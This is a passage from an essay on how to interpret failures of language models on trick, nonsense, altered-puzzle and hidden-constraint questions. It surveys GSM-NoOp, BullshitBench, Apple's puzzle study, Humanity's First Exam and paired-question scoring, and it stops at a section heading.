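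*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a repeat of the test, run in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the researchers used Opus 4.6 to write new clauses, 945 of which were usable. On the full set, accuracy dropped by almost the same amount as in the original paper. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 label the clauses and kept only the 117 it classed as truly irrelevant. On those, accuracy dropped by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

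The researchers conclude that the models had made a reasonable guess about what the questioner meant. That may be right, but the filter is a weak point. Opus labeled the clauses too, and the two models often disagreed, with one keeping 12% and the other 36%. The discarded clauses include "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which few shoppers would use to work out today's bill. A language model may call a clause ambiguous because such clauses mislead language models, in which case the filter removes the failures the test is meant to detect.

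Testing people on the same questions would show which clauses mislead a reasonable reader, but neither group of researchers reports doing this. Without that comparison, the drop in the models' scores is poor evidence that they can't reason. The repeat shows that an irrelevant clause alone doesn't make recent models fail, since they handled 117 such clauses almost perfectly.

Better questions would make the dispute easier to settle. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier test sets for clauses that are obviously off topic, such as the humidity in a pet store when the question is about the number of cats. One of their own problems gives a worker's hourly wage, the overtime rate after eight hours and a $2 deduction for shifts under four hours, then asks about ten-hour shifts. The deduction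 doesn't apply, but it's natural to mention it because employers usually state all their pay rules together. We therefore can't excuse a model that subtracts the $2 by saying the speaker must have meant it to.

### Questions that make no sense

Some questions assume something false or meaningless. In 2020 Kevin Lacker found that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, answered such questions seriously. Asked how many eyes a blade of grass has, it answered that it has one. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then wrote in a short introduction to the prompt that the AI answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports a larger trial with more examples in the prompt, in which GPT-3 recognized 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones.

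Most of the false alarms were sensible questions that GPT-3 had no way to answer, such as "What have I got in my pocket?" Others came from the examples in the prompt. GPT-3 rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" when both examples starting with "How" were nonsense, and accepted it after the prompt included two sensible ones. It also rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", probably because one of the nonsense examples mentioned rainbows and Hawaii.

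The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter drew a much stronger conclusion from questions like these in his 2022 article *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. GPT-3 had told him and a colleague that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. He called its answers "cluelessly clueless" and wrote that there were no concepts behind them.

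A post on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, replied with the "yo be real" prompt. One commenter compared GPT-3 to a student who bluffs through an exam, assuming that the teacher expects some answer. Schoolchildren do behave this way. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six calculated an answer from the two numbers.

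Another commenter objected that the prompt makes the task much easier because it includes a warning that nonsense is coming. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so GPT-3 might initially assign a question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense. The warning might raise that to 1 in 3. Suppose the model objects only when it assigns nonsense a probability of at least 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Starting from 1 in 3, or odds of 1 to 2, the wording of the question has to multiply the odds by 8. Starting from 1 in 10,000, it has to multiply them by about 40,000. An odd combination of words, such as "transport" and "Egypt", might be enough to multiply the odds by 8, but multiplying them by 40,000 seems to require some understanding of what bridges and countries are.

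The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was picking out unusual questions instead of meaningless ones. He gave it a third reply option, "I don't know". It still answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, though the question has a simple answer (no, there are nine muses and eight planets). It answered "I don't know" when asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of a driver's license. Davis judged GPT-3 better than chance at spotting nonsense, but unreliable. GPT-3 could therefore recognize some nonsense when the prompt gave it that option, which is less than its defenders claimed but more than Hofstadter's examples suggested. Commenters on LessWrong later reported that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions without a special prompt.

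Harder questions still fool more recent models. In 2026, Arena, a site that ranks AI models, published results for the second version of Peter Gostev's BullshitBench. Its 100 questions combine real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in ways that make no sense. Three AI models judge whether each reply clearly rejects the question, partly recognizes the problem or accepts the nonsense. Across 88 model configurations, the rate of clear rejection ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 48%. More reasoning didn't reliably raise the rate, and in several model families it lowered it. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they get.

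*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) offers similar evidence about reasoning. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, including some with false premises. Training for reasoning made models worse at declining, by 24% on average.

The BullshitBench scores should be read with some caution, because all 100 questions are nonsense and a model that objected to everything would get full marks. GPT-3's response about rainbows in Hawaii shows why such a test should include sensible questions too. The questions also use technical vocabulary, so only specialists would find them easy. Still, people who ask AI systems about medicine or law often aren't specialists and can't be expected to notice that their question is confused.

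### Is there a reading on which one should walk?

A person who asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash seems to think that both are options. Walking is an option only if they don't need to bring the car. The car might already be there, or they might be going to book an appointment or buy a sponge. On any of these readings, "walk" is sensible advice.

But each of them requires a fact that a cooperative speaker would have mentioned, by the maxim of quantity. The user did say "I want to wash my car", and by the maxim of relation that should be the reason for the trip. It is more likely that the user hasn't thought about the question, or is testing the model, than that the car is already there. "Drive" is therefore the better answer, and adding "unless the car is already there" improves it.

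One of Jo's experiments also counts against the idea that the models were answering a sensible reading of the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly failed even when the prompt placed the car in the user's driveway, so the failures can't be explained by an assumption that the car was at the car wash. The model could still have interpreted the trip as one to book an appointment, but then its answer would probably mention the booking.

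### When the speaker is careless or insincere

At best, the conversational defense shows that an answer would be reasonable if the speaker were careful and sincere. Some jobs require people to check whether the speaker is. A pharmacist who fills a prescription for ten times the normal dose can't excuse the mistake by pointing out that doctors usually mean what they write. AI systems in use are often in a similar position. Their users mistype numbers, misremember contracts and ask about laws that don't exist. Some users are joking, testing the system or deliberately attacking it. A system that handles such requests needs to be able to notice false assumptions. A test that breaks the rules of conversation can measure that ability, though its results are weak evidence about arithmetic or logic.

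Constant suspicion would be a poor remedy. Suppose that one request in 1,000 has a false premise, and that a model objects to 90% of those but also to 5% of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would rightly object to 90 and wrongly object to 4,995. Fewer than 2% of its objections would be justified, and users would soon ignore them.

Often the model can answer and state its assumption, as in "190 kiwis, counting the small ones". This gives a sincere user a few more words to read and shows a careless user what to correct. Stating the assumption is not enough when the system acts on its own answer, because the user may see the assumption only after the harm is done. For example, before deleting files because the user says there is a backup, a system should check that the backup exists.

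## Inability, or a lapse in performance?

A person or model may get a clear question with true premises wrong and still be able to answer it correctly, just as an accountant who adds up a column wrongly at the end of a long day still knows how to add. Linguists call the underlying ability competence and its use on a given occasion performance. Philosophers and psychologists later used this distinction to defend human reasoning, and some now use it to defend language models.

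### From grammar to reasoning

In 1965 Noam Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance as the use of that knowledge in real situations, where memory is limited and attention wanders. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) recounts his view that people can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences because they follow unconscious grammatical rules. The rules allow some sentences that hardly anyone can follow by ear, such as "The key the guest the porter greeted lost was brass." With pencil and paper, people can work out that the porter greeted a guest, the guest lost a key, and the key was brass. On Chomsky's account, they already knew the grammar when they heard the sentence but ran out of memory.

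The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen extended this idea to reasoning in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), and argued that experiments cannot show people to be irrational. Judging that people reason badly requires a standard of good reasoning, and Cohen thought that this standard can come only from people's own intuitions about which inferences are sound, organized into a consistent system. But a theory of human competence has to explain those same intuitions, just as a grammar explains which sentences speakers accept. The standard therefore matches the competence, so no experiment can show that the competence falls short. On this view, an apparent error in an experiment may be a lapse, a gap in someone's mathematical education, or a result of the experimenter applying the wrong standard.

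The main objection is that intuitions can be wrong even after people have thought them over. In 1980 Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that many people expect red after a run of black at roulette, and that some would defend the principle behind this on reflection. Cohen's test would make the gambler's fallacy a sound rule for them. He could reply that they would give it up after learning some probability theory, but then the standard comes from the theory, and untrained competence can fall short of it. The comparison with grammar also fails. English speakers as a group can't be mistaken about what counts as English, because their usage determines it, but gamblers can all be mistaken about roulette, because their beliefs don't affect the wheel.

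Momentary inattention can't explain all the errors people make on the classic problems. Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported in 2000 that errors on many of these problems are correlated, and that people with higher scores on academic aptitude tests make fewer of them. If every error were a lapse, a person's mistake on one problem would not help to predict mistakes on others. The correlations were modest, so some of the errors may still be lapses.

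### Fair comparisons between people and machines

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He and Zhenglong Zhou had earlier studied image classifiers that label abstract patterns as familiar objects. A person can see that a striped pattern looks like a school bus but isn't one. A classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list with no entry for "looks like a school bus". When people saw the classifier's options and had to guess its choice, they did much better than chance. Firestone recommended putting people and machines under the same restrictions, or adapting the task to each, as biologists do when they compare species.

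Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a comparison that lacked this care. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in nested sentences like the one about the key. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

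Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers mostly use the distinction to discount a model's successes, and seldom ask whether a model might fail despite having the ability. They identify three kinds of outside factor that can cause such failures.

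One cause of a lapse is an extra demand unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank tested models' grammar by asking which of two sentences was better, such as "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and by measuring which one the models gave a higher probability. Models often scored higher with the second method, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

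Another factor is too little computation. An experimental model called Huginn-0125 can repeat its internal processing before it answers. In one test sentence, someone needed larger jars for some glow sticks because something was too big. The model identified the jars as too big after a few repetitions, but switched to the glow sticks after more.

The third is interference between processes inside the model. Small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, can develop a general method while answers memorized earlier still cause mistakes. In the car wash failures, the short distance may similarly outweigh the hidden constraint.

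### Counting letters

In 2024 chatbots became notorious for saying that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual explanation is tokenization. Before a language model receives text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are common chunks of characters, and replaces each with a number. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model gets three numbers that don't show the letters. To count the r's, it must have learned from its training data how each chunk is spelled. A person who has only ever heard the word would have a similar problem.

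This explains why the question is easy for people and hard for models, but tokenization is probably only part of the trouble. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), Fu, Ferrando and colleagues found that models could usually tell which letters a word contains. The errors came mostly in words where letters occur more than once, which suggests that counting itself is hard for models. One can separate the two problems by asking the model to spell the word out, one letter per line, before it counts. If it spells the word correctly and still gets the wrong total, tokenization doesn't explain the error.

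Whether a test can fairly require counting depends on what the test is meant to measure. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that models match people on puzzles such as completing a sequence of letters by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. They inferred that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. That is a reasonable defense in a test of analogy, but it would not excuse a model that miscounts when checking whether a product name fits a 12-character limit, because that task requires counting.

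### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

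On easy puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning models. The reasoning models were ahead on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain puzzle size every model's accuracy dropped to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to reason less, although they were well under their length limit. Including the solution method in the prompt did not prevent the collapse. The researchers took these results as evidence of basic limits on the models' reasoning.

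Alex Lawsen soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Claude Opus as an author. Lawsen intended it partly as a joke and later acknowledged mistakes in it, but two of its points are easy to check. First, the models had to write out every move. At ten tokens per move, 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, far above the limit of 64,000. Second, some puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but Apple included such puzzles and marked the models wrong. Lawsen also reported that models could write a correct program for 15 disks, but they may have remembered it, because textbooks print that program.

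The output limit doesn't explain the whole collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at ten disks, where even writing the list twice would take only about 20,000 tokens. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. On river crossing, however, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs once the researchers removed the impossible puzzles.

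Small error rates also add up over long solutions. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish eight disks without an error 77% of the time, but ten disks only 36% of the time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues had a small model choose one move at a time, repeating each choice until one answer was far enough ahead in a vote. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The models could therefore make the individual moves but could not make hundreds in a row unaided. Apple's test did measure this failing, which is narrower than an inability to reason.

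### Claims that no result could refute

The defense has its own weakness because it can explain away any failure. If a model fails, one can suppose that some obstacle hid its ability, and if removing that obstacle makes no difference, one can suppose another. Cohen's argument protected human rationality from every experiment in this way, and the phrase "ideal conditions" in Millière and Rathkopf's definition could do the same for machines.

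Millière and Rathkopf try to prevent this by treating each case as an empirical question. A factor counts as an outside obstacle only if it worsens performance and is independent of the ability in question, and they want studies of a model's inner workings to supplement the tests. In practice, a defender should say beforehand which change will reveal the ability, and accept the result if it doesn't. The change also must not supply the ability it is meant to reveal. Lampinen's examples could have taught the models the task rather than just explained it, but the people had been trained too, so the comparison was still fairer than the original.

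How often a model gets something right is easier to establish, because one can ask again. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on the grade-school problems of GSM8K in several wordings. Of the problems it failed in the standard wording, the median model solved 64% in at least one other wording, but only 28% in most of the others. It also failed at least one other wording of 18% of the problems it had originally solved. So a single answer is poor evidence that a model either lacks an ability or has it dependably.

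Repeating a question in the same words can miss much of this variation. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measured how well models call software tools when set to choose their most probable output. Rewording the prompts changed the scores 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning them did. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt that produces no failure in a few tries may still fail some of the time. Even a prompt that fails half the time has about a 1 in 16 chance of producing no errors in four tries.

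### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a test that combines repetition with rewording. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected popular social media posts about elementary mistakes by AI models, used these and other sources to list basic skills, and then wrote new questions for each skill. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. For one prompt, a model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

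The simplest score is pass@1, the share of single answers that are right. For k tries at the same prompt, pass@k is the chance that at least one is right, and passᵏ is the chance that all of them are. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and passᵏ = pᵏ.

The family versions apply the same idea to four related prompts. Family pass⁴ requires four right answers to each prompt, or 16 in all. Family pass@4 requires success at least once instead of every time. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two the Family Reliability Gap.

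They ran each prompt six times, so they had to estimate the chance that four tries would all succeed. Shunyu Yao and colleagues, who introduced passᵏ in 2024, estimate this as the share of possible sets of k tries that contain no errors. Six runs contain 15 different sets of four. If one of the six answers is wrong, only 5 of those sets are free of errors, so the prompt's score falls from 1 to one third.

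The five best of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass⁴. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led on that last metric with 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Part of this drop is simple arithmetic. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top five did far better. If a model were instead always right or always wrong on a given prompt, repetition would add no failures. If the four prompts also failed independently, 89% of families would pass (0.97⁴), which is much closer to the 85.8% that Kelly and colleagues found. For GPT-6.2 Astra, whose pass@1 was 97.8%, the first calculation gives 70% and the second 91%, just below its actual score of 92.4%.

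The best models' errors therefore cluster on certain prompts or families rather than occurring at random. If all of them fell within the 14% of families that fail, about one answer in five there would be wrong. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, seem to follow the same pattern. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a finding that agents' success can fall from 60% on one run to 25% when they have to succeed on all eight runs. If the errors were independent, it would have fallen below 2%.

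The 100% on family pass@4 doesn't prove that the models have the ability and merely use it inconsistently, because a model can get one answer right by luck. If a model can't count the mugs and guesses among five likely numbers, it will be right at least once in four tries 59% of the time, and at least once in 16 tries 97% of the time.

The errors on images do look more like a limited ability than a lapse. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of wrong answers involved a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounted objects. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, so these prompts had at least about twice the error rate of the text prompts. More reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols, because reasoning longer from a misread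 image does little to correct the answer. The larger improvement on text means that too little computation was part of the problem there.

### How a question got into the exam

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The five were GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1. Each question therefore had 20 chances to produce an error. If each model fails a question 1% of the time, the probability that the question is kept is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. At an error rate of 5%, the probability is about 64%.

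So the rule excludes most questions that models almost always answer correctly, but admits some. This makes the exam's questions harder for models than easy questions in general, so the 85.8% doesn't measure how reliable models are on easy questions. The rule can also make models appear to improve when they haven't. A question with a true error rate of 1% gets in only if models miss it at least once in 20 tries, an observed error rate of at least 5%. When later models miss it 1% of the time, they seem to have improved.

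The choice of the five models may also have affected the ranking. Google and Anthropic each had two models on the panel and OpenAI had one. If new models inherit some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam contains more questions aimed at the weaknesses of Gemini and Claude. This could account for part of OpenAI's lead, although we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

The human raters had the opposite advantage. Faisal reports that the exam included an original question only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly. Even so, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the 96% to 98% of the best models. People might still do better on the strict measure, because someone who understands one question in a family will probably understand the other three.

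Each question also had to have "shock value", meaning that a leading model's failure would look absurd given what the model can otherwise do. Kelly and colleagues justify the exam by citing the needs of automated workflows and critical tasks, but shock value is a poor guide to those needs. Miscounting steaming mugs is embarrassing but harmless, while misreading a faint decimal point on a medicine label could kill a patient, even though the mistake would surprise few people.

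### Why a component gets no excuse

It is fair to excuse a lapse when judging whether a model understands something. Mathematicians make mistakes in proofs, and nobody concludes that they can't do mathematics. Likewise, if a model solves a kind of problem in many different forms, an occasional mistake doesn't show that it lacks understanding.

Someone who builds the model into a larger system needs to know how often it will fail. Rojas notes that a model with a single-try score of 96% to 98% can still fail most tasks with many steps. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, a 23-step task fails about half the time. When a failed step loses a customer's order, it doesn't help the customer that the model could have handled that step correctly.

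The kind of failure still matters for choosing a remedy. If a model makes independent errors 10% of the time, taking the majority answer from three tries cuts the error rate to 2.8%. The system that solved the 20-disk puzzle uses the same principle. If the model makes the same mistake every time, all three votes will be wrong, and the builder needs a different model, a conventional program or a person for that step. Since the errors in Humanity's First Exam cluster, a builder should check prompt by prompt whether wrong answers vary or repeat before relying on votes.

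Showing that a component is reliable also takes far more evidence than showing that a model has an ability. To be 95% confident that a system misreads fewer than one label in 1,000, a hospital would need about 3,000 independent tries on typical labels with no errors.

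## Does the answer change when the facts change? Altered puzzles and paired questions

A hospital can learn from an error rate on typical inputs how often a system is right, but not whether its answers depend on the facts that should decide them. It can test this by changing one of those facts and asking again. Several research groups suspect that models give stock answers to famous puzzles even when a changed detail makes those answers wrong.

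### Famous puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by editing 97 well-known puzzles as little as possible to make the solutions obvious. They called the results "unpuzzles". In one original, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens them all, the second closes every second one, the third opens or closes every third one, and so on, until 10 lockers are left open. The unpuzzle stops after the second person, which leaves 50 open, but a Gemini model still answered 10.

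All ten models did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. OpenAI's reasoning models fell less, with o1 dropping from 86.7% to 59.8% and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%.

Human graders also found material from the original puzzle in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and in 38 of o1's. In 22 cases, o1 reached a wrong answer by giving almost exactly the original solution. One was an edited Linda problem, in which the description states that Linda is active in the feminist movement. The options are that she is a bank teller and that she is active in the feminist movement, so the second is certain. o1 chose "bank teller" and explained the conjunction rule, which is irrelevant because neither option contains the other.

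Sometimes reusing the old solution still led to the right answer. In another puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. Can they all end up the same color? Each meeting changes the difference between any two colors' numbers by 0 or 3. For only one color to remain, the other two must reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3. The differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. o1 answered "yes", but it showed only that the old argument no longer rules out a single color, which doesn't prove that the chameleons can reach one.

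To test whether the familiar wording was to blame, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the unpuzzles to new settings, for example by turning the chameleons into soccer fans. All nine models tested did better on the new versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. The researchers concluded that the models could solve such easy problems but were misled by the resemblance to a famous puzzle. Their selection of items exaggerates this effect. The unpuzzle writers had instructions to keep editing until large models failed, while the model that wrote each new version had to be able to answer it. These two filters would create a gap even if the wording had no effect.

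Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and tested 11 models on them. They report that the leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but on the variants human graders gave o3 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five open models scored between 22% and 50%. They gained 5 to 10 percentage points when the prompt forbade outside knowledge and unstated assumptions.

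Some of these variants are poor questions, so the 59.7% for o3 is probably too harsh. In a classic riddle, a condemned man should choose the room with lions that haven't eaten in three years, because they are dead. The variant changes three years to three days. GPT, Gemini and Claude models still chose the lions, and claimed that the animals would be dead or harmless by then. That is a real error, and recall of the original explains it well. But the answer key says the man should choose the room "full of fireplace of raging fires", because the fire is in a fireplace, and few readers would be sure of that. Another variant states that three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and asks for the probability that two collide. The key gives 0, since all of them go clockwise. One model explained that it had taken the phrase to mean that each ant picks a direction at random,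 which is a sensible reading of a garbled sentence. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that models do much worse than people on the variants, but they report scores only for models.

### Riddles without the trick

The best evidence on newer models comes from *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. Both versions end with the question of how this is possible.

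Nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. One hundred people did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5%, compared with 50.5% on the real ones. The drop varied widely among models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% to 30.1%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%.

A follower of Grice would object that nobody asks "How is this possible?" about something ordinary, so the question itself suggests a trick. The scoring partly allowed for this by accepting unusual answers that worked, such as a horse called Sunday that left on a Monday. People given the same wording also mostly coped with it. But they had an advantage, because each person answered three riddles of each kind in one sitting and could notice that some had no trick, while the models got each question in a separate conversation.

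All nine models also ran without extended reasoning, and the reasoning models did better than most other models on the unpuzzles. We can therefore infer little from these results about the reasoning models of late 2026, which none of the three studies tested.

Fascendini and colleagues also tested the recall hypothesis more directly. They gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The second effect was modest. Recall that was one standard deviation stronger was associated with a drop in the chance of solving the altered version from, for example, 50% to about 43%. This is still better evidence of recall than the average scores, because it links failures to the particular riddles a model had memorized.

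A model can also fail an easy puzzle without having memorized a harder one. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards, but it failed on a board one move from the solution. When the board was already solved, it kept making moves until it broke the rules. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%. Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the training data probably contained no boards that easy.

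Trivial versions of famous puzzles are rare in ordinary text too, since there is little reason to publish them. So some failures on altered puzzles may come from a lack of similar examples rather than from recall. The comparison with Bhatia's model is loose, because that model was trained only on puzzle solutions, while a chatbot's training data also covers many other easy problems.

### Why a right answer is ambiguous

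A model can also get the original question right by always recommending driving, even to someone who only wants to pay a bill at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* therefore proposes scoring each question together with a version without the constraint.

Let p_A be the rate at which a model chooses the action that respects the constraint (here, driving) when the constraint applies, and let p_R be the rate at which it chooses that action when the constraint does not apply. The model's selectivity is

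S = p_A − p_R.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

½ × [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S)/2.

A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1. It would score 100% on the car wash question alone, but its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as a coin flip. A model with p_A = 0.8 and p_R = 0.1 has a selectivity of 0.7 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

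Scoring only the questions where the constraint applies gives p_A. It differs from balanced accuracy by

p_A − (1 + S)/2 = ½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)].

Here p_R is how often the model applies an absent constraint, and 1 − p_A is how often it misses a real one. One-sided scoring overrates a model that makes the first error more often and underrates one that makes the second more often. For example, the model with p_A = 0.8 and p_R = 0.1 misses 20% of real constraints but applies absent ones only 10% of the time, so its one-sided score of 0.80 is below its balanced accuracy of 0.85.

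Pairs are also a good test for artifacts. If the form of the question pushes a model toward one option, it does so in both versions, so that push alone can't produce high selectivity. This holds only if the two versions differ only in the relevant fact, because otherwise the model might respond to some other difference. Low selectivity is harder to interpret, because a strong push toward one option can hide an ability the model has.

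### What the distance curves show

The experiment with seven open models that compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" also included a version of this paired test. The researchers varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, for a trip to the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. At each distance they computed

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model favors walking. A score of 2.2, for example, means that "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive".

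The results suggest that the models treated the constraint as one consideration among others. If the constraint had settled the question, the score for the car wash would have been negative and roughly the same at every distance. Instead, the car wash curve fell with distance much as the coffee shop curve did, but was lower by a fairly constant amount. The two curves had correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, and the constraint lowered the score by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. The same pattern appeared for trips to a gas station and a tire shop.

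GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to answer correctly, but a single answer reveals little about how much the constraint affected a model. The constraint lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score for walking by only 2.5, compared with 10.1 for Qwen3-4B, which answered incorrectly. GPT-OSS-120B was right because it hardly favored walking to begin with. For coffee 10 meters away, it scored 0.9, while Qwen3-4B scored 26.7. Some models are more confident about everything, so these scores are only roughly comparable. But GPT-OSS-120B also made the expected mistake when the constraint had less effect. At the tire shop, the constraint lowered its score by 0.5, and it favored walking at 10 meters.

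Weighing a cue against a constraint like this is reasonable when trading price against quality, but not when deciding whether to drive to a car wash, because the car has to be there.

A model is wrong if it favors walking at short distances, but a falling curve can be reasonable. Someone 10 kilometers from the car wash has two reasons to drive, the distance and the need to bring the car, and can be surer than someone who lives next door. In similar tests that varied the price of a service or the distance to carry a heavy purchase, the curves had related shapes, but most models chose correctly at every value. The scores come from the first word of an answer, before the model has written any reasoning, so they describe its initial leaning, which reasoning might correct.

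### Five hundred prompts

To see how common such failures are, the researchers wrote a benchmark of 500 prompts and gave each one to 14 models ten times. The core of the benchmark is 142 scenarios in which a salient cue, such as a low price or a short distance, competes with a hidden constraint. Some constraints require something to be present, as the car must be at the car wash. Others concern whether the method can do the job, whether a business offers the service, whether a precondition holds, or whether a necessary step has been completed or a deadline met.

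The models averaged 61.5% on presence constraints and between 81.7% and 93.3% on each of the other types. On presence, Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4%, GPT-5.4 60.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.1%. Accuracy was higher when the cue was weaker, as the distance curves would suggest. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, the models averaged 70.0% with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one.

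The benchmark also has 141 prompts with the constraint removed, and accuracy on these was lower, at 73.9%. This suggests that some models favor the cautious option, but the paired prompts differ too much to prove it. In one pair, the user wants a clean car before a road trip in one prompt and is picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday in the other. On average, the two versions differ in length by ten words. When the researchers checked 100 of these pairs against the stricter standard they adopted later, only four passed.

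### One hundred matched pairs

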